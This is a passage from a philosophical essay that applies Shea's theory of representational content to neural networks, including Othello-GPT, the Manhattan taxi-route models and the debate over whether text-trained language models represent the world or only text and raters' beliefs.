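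Next, they set the features for one concept or relation to zero and amplified those for another. When they replaced the features for China with those for Nigeria in a question about China's official language, the model's most likely answer became "English", with a probability of 71%. The table shows how often such changes led to the expected wrong answer. Without these changes, the model answered all the questions correctly.

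| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translations of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are strong evidence of use, especially because Deng and colleagues tested the groups with differently worded questions. The verb results are much weaker. When the researchers replaced only the relation, their success rate was 0% for synonyms, antonyms and past tenses. They also chose groups partly because manipulating them had predictable effects, so the success rates don't show how often the method would find such groups in general. Automatically generated descriptions of the features, based on the text that activates them, were often unhelpful. For example, none of the groups for prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

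Switching a state off weakens all its correlations at once, so it can't replace the evidential test. If we switched off node 1 in ALCOVE, the machine would do worse with *e*1 whether the node represented *e*1 itself, its features or its category. Activating node 1 artificially is more informative. The machine then puts *e*3 in the wrong box but still puts *e*2 in the right one. This shows that the node's effect depends on the category, which we already knew, but not whether the node represents the exemplar or the category.

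Neither method shows what training stabilized. Amplifying a state can even produce an effect that the state never had during training. To claim that a state carries UE information, researchers also need evidence that the outcome it contributes to is a task function, and ideally that the correlation helped to make it one. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of this kind. Their network's plans emerged during training at the same time as its ability to do better when given extra time to compute. This connects the plans to a gain in performance while training was still shaping the network, but it doesn't establish that the plans caused the gain.

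### Many dispositions at once

Deep networks also differ from ALCOVE in their representational vehicles. According to Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, representations in a deep network are patterns of activation across a layer, not the activity of individual nodes. He describes a basic deep network as trained to have many input–output dispositions at once. A single set of weights has to map some images to the label "train" and others to "cherry". How the network should respond to pictures of trains has almost no bearing on how it should respond to pictures of cherries, so learning a new response can destroy old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

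Shea calls the steps in such a network content-specific, meaning that each step leads to correct results only because of the particular contents at its input and output. For example, someone might move directly from *Fido is a dog* to *Fido barks*, but the same move would go wrong for a parrot. By contrast, the procedure for inferring *Abe flies* from *all sparrows fly* and *Abe is a sparrow* can be used for robins or anything else. Shea argues that a basic deep network is a good model of what people do automatically, such as recognising a cat, but that human-like intelligence also requires procedures that work the same way whatever the content.

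Shea thinks explicit memory makes such procedures especially useful. Some game-playing systems store each situation they encounter along with the reward that followed. They then compare each new situation with every stored one, using the same measure of similarity. Explicit memory isn't strictly necessary for such procedures, and it isn't sufficient either, because a network can process a remembered state as just another specific input. Networks can also learn these procedures without engineers building them in by hand. He cites evidence that parts of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn fairly general operations, such as keeping track of which words refer to the same thing.

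By this standard, ALCOVE is an odd example. Its first step applies the same similarity formula to every exemplar, much as those game-playing systems do with their stored situations. Kruschke also notes that ALCOVE avoids the catastrophic interference that affects standard networks. Its exemplars are part of its fixed structure, so they aren't explicit memories in Shea's sense, but only the step from exemplar to category is clearly content-specific.

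That makes it risky to generalise from ALCOVE, because Shea needed to know its algorithm to decide between exemplar and category contents. We know that ALCOVE's hidden layer compares the current object with stored examples, and in the device on the line, subtraction ruled out most ways of assigning contents to its states. A content-specific step makes sense only given the contents we have already assigned to its input and output, so it helps us much less in checking them. Researchers have more evidence where part of a network performs the same operation on many different contents, because an assignment that fits one case must also fit the others.

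## Finding internal structure that a network uses

The contents discussed so far have all come from correlations between a state and a condition. With structural correspondence, Shea's other exploitable relation, content comes from relations between states. Researchers sometimes say that a trained network has an internal map or model of its world. To judge such claims on Shea's account, we have to distinguish a map from a collection of separate signals that each track one thing.

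### Why a match is not enough

Shea starts with a loose definition. There is a structural correspondence between a relation V on some vehicles and a relation H on some things in the world if and only if a function *f* maps the vehicles onto those things, leaving none out, and for every pair of vehicles

V(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) ↔ H(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ)).

Two vehicles stand in relation V exactly when the things they map to stand in relation H. On a road map, V could be *within 5 cm of* and H could be *within 5 km of*.

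This definition is far too easy to satisfy. Suppose a café, a park and a station stand in a row, with the park between the other two. Map a spoon to the café, a key to the park and a coin to the station. Let V be the relation that holds between the spoon and the key, and between the key and the coin, but not between the spoon and the coin. V matches *next to* perfectly. If we map the coin to the park and the key to the station instead, we can choose different pairs for V. We can also include extra objects, because several vehicles can map to the same thing. Any three units in any network therefore correspond to this row of places, whatever the network learned.

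The trick works because V can be any list of pairs. Shea doesn't solve this by insisting on natural relations, which he thinks would exclude too much. He restricts V and H according to what they do for the system. A structural correspondence is exploitable by a system S if and only if:

(i) the processing in S is sensitive to V in a systematic way; and

(ii) the relation H, and the things it holds between, are significant for S.

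"Systematic" means that V must affect later processing in the same kind of way whichever vehicles it relates. Significance depends on the system's task functions. Shea points out that the pebbles on a London parade ground already corresponded, under some mapping, to the towns, mountains and rivers of India. The Survey of India was still a great achievement because people could read and use the distances on its maps.

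An exploitable structural correspondence is a UE structural correspondence if it also plays an unmediated role in explaining how S performs its task functions, through an algorithm that the vehicles and V implement. In that case, when V holds between two vehicles, it represents that H holds between the things those vehicles map to. Like UE information, a UE structural correspondence is sufficient for content.

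### Place cells

Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains neurons called place cells. Each one fires when the rat is in a particular location, so together they accurately indicate where it is. A rat could use that information to learn to pull a lever in one corner of an arena, without using any relation between the cells. The cells also aren't arranged in the brain like the places they stand for.

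The relation that matters is co-activation, in which activity in one place cell tends to activate another. As a rat explores, it builds up these links between the cells for nearby places. When the rat rests or sleeps, its place cells fire in sequences that follow routes it has taken before. Before the rat moves, they also fire in sequences that lead to places where it has found food or has seen someone put food.

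Shea supposes, in line with current evidence, that rats use these sequences to plan. In his simplified version, the brain runs through several sequences that end at the food and picks the shortest. For example, suppose each step takes 10 milliseconds. If one sequence reaches the cell for the food's location in 4 steps (40 milliseconds) and another in 7 (70 milliseconds), the rat follows the first route. This works because cells that activate each other stand for places that are close together, so a shorter sequence usually means a shorter walk.

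Here V is co-activation and H is closeness in space. The planning process is sensitive to co-activation, but not to the colour of the cells or where they sit in the hippocampus. Closeness is significant because getting to the food is a task function. It is a task function because the rat can do it from many starting points and finding food there stabilized the behaviour. The co-activation of two cells therefore represents that their places are near each other.

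The links between the cells represent something that the cells' separate correlations with places do not, because a link can be wrong while every cell still fires in the right place. If the cells for two distant places came to activate each other, any sequence that used the link would be misleadingly short, and the rat might take a long way round.

### Structure that goes unused

The honeybee's dance also has an obvious structure. Different dances indicate different directions, and the relations between dances match the relations between directions. But a bee deciding where to fly responds to one dance and doesn't compare it with others. Shea concludes that bees exploit the correlation between each dance and the location of nectar, but not the structural correspondence.

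The orderly arrangement is still useful because it lets one compact mechanism handle a huge number of directions, including new ones, and because a slightly wrong dance sends a bee in roughly the right direction. Many networks probably have states that are orderly in this way. A smooth arrangement of activation patterns could help a network generalise even if nothing in the network compares one pattern with another.

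A harder case is an imaginary driverless car that Shea takes from the philosopher Robert Cummins. A pin moves along a slot in a card, and the slot's bends steer the wheels through a track with matching bends. The car doesn't detect its position as it moves. It starts with the pin in the right place, and its turning wheels move the pin along the card by a corresponding amount. Distances on the card help the car keep track of its position, so Shea counts the structure as exploited, provided that navigating the track is a task function. If the car constantly detected its position and set the pin accordingly, it would not be exploiting that structure.

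Shea adds that V must exist independently of how later processing reacts to the vehicles. Otherwise even a look-up table would qualify, because similar reactions to some of its entries would count as structure even if the entries were otherwise unrelated. This restriction matters especially for networks, where much of what we might call structure consists of what the weights do with each pattern.

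### Structure and correlation

If V holds between two place cells, their places are more likely to be close together, so V correlates with H. Shea agrees that most structural correspondences carry correlational information, but he gives three reasons for distinguishing the two, even though this correlation may seem to give V its content.

A system can use a relation between states just for what the relation correlates with. For example, the brain can use how much the two eyes turn towards each other to judge an object's distance. If one signal represents the left eye's angle and another the right eye's, the difference between the signals correlates with the distance. The difference then represents the distance, which the brain has worked out from the two angles, rather than a relation between the eye directions. So using a relation between representations isn't enough for structural representation.

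A vehicle can also get its content from structure alone. Suppose a rat gained a place cell that had links to other place cells but didn't respond to the rat's location. Shea thinks the cell would represent a place because of those links, and the rat could use it in planning straight away.

Finally, a structural correspondence could be accidental. Groups of neurons can spontaneously start firing in repeating cycles. If a cycle happened to have ten stages whose timing matched ten stages in the life of a plant, an animal could use it to work out how long the plant would take to get from one stage to another. But the cycle would carry no information about the plant, because it would have been the same whatever the plant did.

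A critic could reply that if learning recruited this cycle because it fitted the plant, the animal's use of it isn't accidental and does carry information about the plant. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine Shea's argument, because the match existed before the learning and explains why the learning succeeded. Such cases will be rare in trained networks, because training usually creates both the relations and the network's use of them. For a network, the practical question is whether it uses the relation as a relation.

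### Approximate matches

The definition requires an exact match, which Shea treats as an idealization. A rat's success is explained by a match that was close enough on the occasions that stabilized its behaviour. Suppose one route is 40 cm long and another is 50 cm. If the distances in the rat's sequences are off by at most 10%, the shorter route registers as no more than 44 cm and the longer one as at least 45 cm, so the rat always chooses the shorter route. If the errors can reach 20%, the routes could register as 48 cm and 40 cm, and the rat could choose the longer one.

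If the match only has to be approximate, co-activation corresponds to distance in many slightly different ways. Shea's evidential test can help us choose between them if we use the accuracy of the match in place of the strength of a correlation. The test counts against vague contents such as *quite far away*, which could apply equally to both routes. Several precise mappings may still explain the behaviour equally well, in which case the content is indeterminate between them.

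A more accurate match also doesn't make a property the content if another property provides a more direct explanation. For the device on the line, brightness wouldn't be the content even if the match with brightness were closer.

### A test for networks

To show that a network has a UE structural correspondence, a researcher would need to do three things:

1. Name a relation among the network's internal states and the relation in the world that it matches.
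2. Show that later processing is sensitive to the relation among the states, ideally by changing it without changing what each state correlates with.
3. Show that the match explains success at a task function, so that the network does worse when the match is less accurate.

Researchers often find that a network's activation patterns are arranged like the things they stand for, with similar patterns for similar things. Finding this arrangement doesn't show that the network is sensitive to it. Shea makes the same point about brains, where a similarity structure can exist without anything computing with it. He finds better evidence of use in an experiment in which people learned to change the outline of a bird into a target outline. The birds varied in neck length and leg length, and distances between patterns of brain activity matched distances in that two-dimensional space. The task required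 people to judge how far one bird was from another, so there was a reason to think they were using those distances.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know where both players' discs are.

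In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate on unseen sequences was still just 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Since the training moves were random, there was little to learn besides which moves were legal, so predicting legal moves is a good candidate for a task function.

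The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Slightly more complex probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, their error rate was about 26%.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. Those probes had classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes that instead classified each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty were up to 99.6% accurate. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such a probe works even on a single-layer version of the network.

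Both teams also edited the network's activations. Li and colleagues changed them until the probe's output indicated a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors per position fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. For boards that cannot arise in legal play, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a vector to the activations. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed whose disc was on a square, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc.

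This is strong evidence of exploited correlations. For each square, the network has a state that correlates with what is on it, and uses that state to predict legal moves. (Whether a network that receives only lists of moves can represent a board is a separate question.) Shea's preference for unmediated explanations also supports the labels that Nanda and colleagues chose. If we said that a state represented a white disc rather than an opponent's disc, we would also have to say whose turn it was to explain why a move was legal.

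The evidence for exploited structure is much weaker. The obvious candidate for H is the layout of the board, since legal moves depend on lines of squares. Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weights for each square, and the squares formed a distorted grid with neighbours near one another. But an untrained network produced a jumbled version of the same grid, and the researchers suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares. The plot doesn't show that the network uses the distances between squares on the grid.

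The network must have some way of combining the right squares, or it couldn't predict legal moves. But its weights might handle each line of squares separately, as a look-up table would. The layout of the board would then be built into the processing, and no relation among the states would represent it. Shea says a computational step can presuppose something about the world, or even represent it implicitly, without being a structural representation.

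Even the states for individual squares explain only part of the network's performance. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it identified the complete board. They suggest that it may use simpler methods once most squares are full. It still used the board states late in the game, since editing them then left an average of only 0.112 errors.

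In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models. They reported up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding and found that the models learned very similar board features. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the original findings as compelling evidence that a model can update an internal record as a situation changes. That conclusion is reasonable, but a record of 64 separate squares can be accurate and useful without being a structural representation.

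### The taxi routes

A street map is a more promising place to look for structure because routes depend directly on how places connect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". They trained one model on the shortest routes between real taxi pickups and drop-offs, another on the shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks.

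Almost every turn the models predicted was legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. These results suggest that the models had learned the map, but Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of this. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model with no information about the board could choose columns at random and still make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

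They therefore tested longer continuations. In the compression test, two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead, so a model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the situations differ, so the model should identify continuations that are possible in one but not the other. They also forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other legal ones. In the table, 1 is a perfect score, and the last two columns give the share of routes that remained legal throughout.

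| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | 10% random detours | 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest on altered maps | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Finally, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes, adding false streets only where a route required them. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. A map drawn from true routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the model's errors, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

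There was a similar contrast in Othello. The model trained on random games did well on both tests, while the one trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board. The championship model had only about 112,000 games to learn from. Its training also stabilized predicting expert moves, which depends only partly on which moves are legal.

These tests examine only a model's outputs, which can be wrong even when its internal map is accurate, just as a traveller with a perfect map can go wrong by misjudging where they are on it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same taxi models and found that the one trained on random walks goes wrong in roughly this way.

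The researchers averaged the model's activations at each intersection to get a characteristic pattern. For 99.6% of intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with the pattern for another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and random replacements produced it only 8% of the time.

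The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a state that correlates with the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to a different direction, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

The model made most of these errors because it lost track of its position. The map-drawing test used destinations a median of 32 moves away, whereas training routes started 9 moves from their destinations. Late in a long ride, when the destination was still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakened and overlapping patterns for other intersections interfered with it. The model then favoured moves that were legal at other intersections. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from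 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers checked, the activations identified the right intersection at the end of both routes. This included the 94 pairs that failed the compression test, so failing it didn't show that the model had confused two places.

There is good evidence of exploited correlations here too, which fits Shea's account well. The states for intersections correlate with the taxi's position, correct representation explains legal moves, and misrepresentation explains many of the illegal ones.

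The model has several candidate structures. A linear readout can predict the latitude and longitude of intersections almost perfectly from their patterns (*R*² = 0.988, where 1 is perfect). But Beckmann and colleagues say they haven't shown that the model uses this geometry, so it fails the sensitivity requirement. Similarity between patterns corresponds better to having the same legal moves than to being close on the map. This arrangement makes many errors harmless, because a move that is legal at the mistaken intersection is often legal at the true one. As with the bee's dance, the arrangement can help without the model comparing any two patterns.

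The best candidate for a structure the network uses is the relation between an intersection and the one that a given move leads to. The researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the model a move, and measured which other pattern grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection, and for 93.3% the correct pattern was among the top five. This resembles the way one place cell activates another. The model also updates its estimate of its position from its earlier estimates, much as Cummins's car moves its pin along the card.

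Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the model meets Shea's exploitation requirement, citing the edits to the taxi's position. But those edits only change which intersection the model represents as its current one. They show that the model uses the states for individual intersections, but they don't show that it uses relations between them. The street test is better evidence, though the relation it reveals may be only what the weights do with a pattern and a move. By contrast, the distances on Cummins's card exist whether or not the pin moves. The rat plans by comparing sequences of co-activation before it sets off, but so far there is no comparable evidence that the taxi model looks ahead along its streets. The compass and the legal moves at the current intersection could account for much of its navigation.

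A comparison between models also gives little evidence that a better match between streets and transitions explains success. The researchers tested how well the next intersection could be read from each model's activations. The table shows the results for three models trained on random walks, one of which also learned to predict its own next internal state.

| Model | Next intersection correct | Success with detours |
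|---|---|---|
| Large | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Small | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Small, also predicting its next state | 94.8% | 78.5% |

The large model has a better match than the ordinary small one but performs worse on detours. Of the two small models, the one with the much better match performs only one percentage point better. The models also differ in other ways, so this isn't a proper evidential test. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the large model's worse performance to its losing track of its position more often.

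The two models trained on shortest routes have much less of a map. The characteristic patterns reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections in one model and 17.1% in the other, and the next intersection was correct in 23.5% and 12.2% of cases, respectively. Yet both had a working goal compass. The evidence supports the claim that these models exploit a correlation with the direction of the destination, but not that they exploit a street map, even though one of them nearly always found the shortest route.

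It remains possible that the random-walk model exploits its internal structure. To test this directly, one could change the link between two intersections without changing the pattern for either, and see whether the taxi chose a different route before reaching them.

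## What language models represent when their task is text

Othello-GPT receives only lists of moves, and the taxi models receive only lists of directions, so their states might represent boards and streets or only sequences of symbols. The same question arises for a general language model about almost everything people write about. If pre-training stabilizes only accurate text prediction, the facts that explain the model's success may also be facts about text.

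In a 2020 thought experiment by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. It may send sensible replies about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the word with a coconut. Bender and Koller were asking whether such a system understands language. A narrower question is whether any of its internal states are about coconuts.

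### A state for Paris

Suppose a purely pre-trained model has an activation pattern that occurs when a passage is about Paris, even if the passage never names the city. Suppressing the pattern lowers the probability the model gives to "Seine" and "Louvre". Later layers therefore use the pattern, but it could represent something about the coming words or about the city.

Shea's preference for unmediated explanations seems to favour content about words over content about the city. The pattern correlates with passages in which "Seine" is likely to come up, and the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next, so the explanation needs no further step. If we start from the pattern's correlation with the city, we have to add that people who write about Paris often mention the Seine. Similarly, an explanation of the frog's reflex that starts with small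 dark things has to add that such things are often food. But avoiding the extra step moves the frog's content outwards, from how an insect looks to its value as food, while it moves the model's content back from the city to the text.

The best reply is that the coming words are too varied to be a single condition. The pattern raises the probability of "Seine" in a sentence about a river, of "Louvre" after a mention of the *Mona Lisa*, and of different strings in Japanese or Arabic. These cases share a subject. As an invented example, a model that handled 200 cities, 20 languages and 50 kinds of sentence case by case would need 200 × 20 × 50 = 200,000 associations. A model that combined separate states for city, language and kind of sentence would need only 200 + 20 + 50 = 270 states. We would have to mention the passages' subjects to explain how the second model handles so many different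 passages.

Shea's account allows this reply, because a state needn't represent the outcome it helps to produce. ALCOVE's input nodes represent size or brightness, although the network uses them only to choose a box. A language model could likewise represent that a passage is about Paris as a step towards predicting words.

A critic can suggest an equally general textual condition: the passage belongs to a family of texts in which certain words, in many languages, tend to occur together. The city explains why this family exists, so it supplies the single reason that Shea requires for an exploitable correlation. But a state needn't represent the reason for a correlation. For example, sofas and cats appear together in family snapshots because both are found in people's homes, but a unit that responds to sofas doesn't thereby represent homes.

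A passage that describes Paris in a way nobody has before can help us decide whether the pattern represents Paris or a familiar mixture of words. If the pattern still occurs and improves the model's predictions, its match with Paris explains the improvement better than its match with the mixture of words. If it occurs only with the familiar vocabulary, the mixture of words is the better candidate. We can't decide between them just from the fact that the model's task is text.

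### The vector grounding argument

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some models trained only on text represent the world. Their title adapts Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" (1990). Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every string of symbols leads only to more strings. A language model computes with vectors (lists of numbers), which also seem to lead only to more vectors and text.

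Researchers use "grounding" for several different things. A word can have links to sensory and motor representations, to other words, or to entries in a database, and speakers can ground a remark by making sure they share an understanding of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of these explains how any representation comes to be about the world in the first place. What does matter is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. In the published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), an internal state has this connection if it meets two conditions:

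(i) it stands in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world; and

(ii) a history of selection has given it the function of carrying this information.

They think condition (i) is the easy one to meet. The training text was written by people who live in the world, so a model that learns from it has an indirect causal link to the things those people wrote about. Most people also have only an indirect link to enriched uranium, because they know of it only from others, but they can still think about it.

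In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams is less sure, noting that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that there is a coconut nearby. This is a serious problem for a content such as *there is a coconut here*, but less so for *coconuts grow on palms*, which many texts reflect regardless of where they were written.

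Condition (ii) is harder to meet, because predicting the next word has a purely linguistic standard of success. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-word prediction a model's proximate function and argue that training can also give the model ultimate functions that involve the world. Their main argument concerns fine-tuning on people's preferences, in which judges compare two answers to the same question and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If the judges consider only factual accuracy, success will depend on whether the answers fit the facts, and training will preserve internal states that help the model give accurate answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking the facts.

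Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure. He argues that it isn't what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and content are separate matters, since very simple organisms have states with content, and a system without any such states could produce impressive text. This answers Grindrod's objection as he states it, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning selects for the right thing.

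Their second, more tentative argument is that pre-training alone is sometimes enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that captures the situation behind the text can predict the text more efficiently than one that memorizes sequences. This generalizes the reply about Paris. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, and they expect such cases only in limited domains, because a game has fixed pieces and strict rules, while most text has neither. What people write about Paris also depends on what they believe about Paris, whereas in the games of random moves a program chose from the legal moves, so no one's beliefs affected the next move.

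Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* links functions to reducing the loss. This doesn't settle what a state represents either, because a state could reduce the loss by tracking what a passage is about or which words it uses.

Coelho Mollo and Millière follow Shea in holding that learning can confer functions and that a system must use the information its states carry. However, they use plain etiological functions. Neither of their conditions requires the outcome to be robust, and they don't use the "unmediated" rule to choose between rival contents. They think traditional worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided, because they see theories of content as scientific explanations. This leaves a gap in their argument, because whether a language model's states represent text or the world is a question about which content those states have.

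### Warsaw, Canberra and the statistics of text

Williams addresses this gap for structural correspondences. Researchers have found many matches between a language model's activations and the world. For example, prompts that mention similar colours produce similar activations, and a simple probe can read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's activations. But such a match could be a side effect of matching how people use words. People's use of "turquoise" and "navy" partly reflects how the colours are related, so activations that match the use of the words will also match the colours to some extent. Like Shea, Williams therefore asks whether the model exploits the match with the world in particular.

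Shea cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) as evidence that a model's processing can be sensitive to relations among its states. The researchers studied how models answer a question about the capital of Poland. Certain layers added a particular vector to the activations, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model processed other prompts, it could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", but it had no effect in 37% of cases.

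The model therefore uses a similar step for many countries. But the added vector may be just part of the processing rather than a relation that the processing detects. Williams speculates that a model might calculate the difference between its patterns for "France" and "Paris", then apply that difference to "Poland". That would be a clear use of a relation between states.

The match must also help to explain success, and being confined to text is an obstacle here. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams decides between the tasks by looking at the model's training. Pre-training stabilizes only probable continuations. Fine-tuning on human feedback selects against answers for being false or unhelpful,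 so he thinks it can give a model the task of answering truthfully.

Williams points out that a purely textual task doesn't rule out content about the world. A pre-trained model might represent the real geography as an intermediate step, then adjust its answer if the text seems to come from someone who knows little geography. To test this, researchers could alter a layer's activations to match either the geography or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves performance more. The test requires a case where the geography and the statistics differ. Williams suggests Australia, whose capital is Canberra but which writers may mention more often with Sydney.

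This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the standard of success matters. Suppose writers complete "the capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. The table compares a model that matches these frequencies with one that gives "Canberra", the correct answer, a probability close to 1. The loss is −ln *p*, as before, averaged over the writers.

| Model's activations match | Probability of "Canberra" | Average loss | True answers |
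|---|---|---|---|
| What people write | 0.60 | 0.67 | 60% |
| The real capital | 0.99 | 1.85 | 99% |

A model pre-trained on text predicts better by matching the text than by matching the facts, so scoring it on true answers uses the wrong standard. Williams makes this criticism of the closest existing experiment, in which Chen and colleagues (2023) shifted two models' activations towards or away from a city's real coordinates. Shifting them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting them closer helped only slightly. But both models had only been pre-trained on text, and the researchers didn't compare these effects with the effect of matching word statistics more closely.

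The numbers in the table understate the case for an intermediate step because they don't distinguish between writers. Suppose the people who write "Sydney" also make other mistakes that identify them. A model could then predict "Canberra" for careful writers and "Sydney" for the rest, and a state that matched the real capital would improve its predictions for careful writers. But a state that matched what careful writers *say* would do just as well, and it would do better whenever they were wrong, as they would be just after Poland moved its capital. Williams has shown that being confined to text doesn't rule out content about the world. But to show that a pre-trained model has such content, one would have to rule out that its states represent informed opinion or crude word frequencies instead.

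### Facts or beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a challenge presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, extends this worry to fine-tuned models. It argues that current models have trouble meeting the requirement for a history of selection. On this view, a pre-trained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together). Fine-tuning then shifts what they represent towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in annotations of a model's outputs.

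The claim about pre-training needs some adjustment to fit Shea's account. How often "Paris" and "Seine" occur together in the training text is a fixed fact that helps explain why training gave the weights their values. Activation patterns change from one passage to the next, so they are better candidates for representing something about the current passage, such as which words are likely to follow, than for representing that fixed frequency.

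The claim about raters' beliefs is stronger. Suppose raters judge answers to 1,000 questions from memory and share the same misconception about 50 of them. A model whose states matched the facts would please them 950 times, while one whose states matched their beliefs would please them all 1,000. Shea's evidential test therefore favours the beliefs. His rule about unmediated explanations does too, because an explanation based on the facts also needs the premise that raters are usually right. In many systems, engineers also train a separate network to predict the raters' preferences and use its scores as the reward.

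If each rater makes different mistakes, what most raters believe will usually be true, and the test may not distinguish representing the facts from representing what most raters believe. If raters look up every answer, their beliefs will match the facts even more closely. But the reward still depends on their verdict, so the toy example of judges who consider only accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model's states are about the facts.

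This reasoning may also imply that a pupil who learns capital cities from marked tests is learning about the teacher, because the feedback depends on the teacher's beliefs. That would be a strange conclusion, and Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that a model is in the same position as the pupil. However, the pupil's knowledge can have consequences that don't depend on any teacher. If the pupil flies to Sydney to visit Australia's parliament, the trip will fail whatever the teacher believes. A model that gets feedback only from raters has no comparable experience.

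The dispute affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a model repeats a myth that nearly all its raters believed. The relevant state is wrong if it represents a fact, but right if it represents what people believe. In the second case, the model has done what training stabilized, even though its answer is false. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that, at least for understanding, a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at it. If so, a model's usefulness as a source of facts would be weak evidence of which of these contents its states have.

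*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) avoids the dispute by separating representation from success. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about that feature, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He argues that language models meet these conditions in some cases, and that table lookup therefore can't explain everything they do. He remains neutral on whether they represent the world or only text.

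Yetman rejects Shea's link between content and success because someone can use a good map backwards and get lost every time. It's still a map, and it explains why they reliably fail. But a street map's makers have already given it content, and no one has done that for a pattern of activation. Dropping the link to success also removes one of the main ways to choose between rival contents. For example, when a model answers "Canberra", its behaviour is related to Australia and to what people write about Australia, and both could meet Yetman's conditions.

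### A connection borrowed from raters

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that the whole approach fails for language models. He accepts that training is a genuine form of selection and asks what it selects for. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so the world its states represent also corrects them. A language model's training favours text that fits other text or that raters approve of. The raters live in the world and care about the facts, but the model receives only their verdict, as a number. He therefore regards the model's connection to the world as borrowed from the raters.

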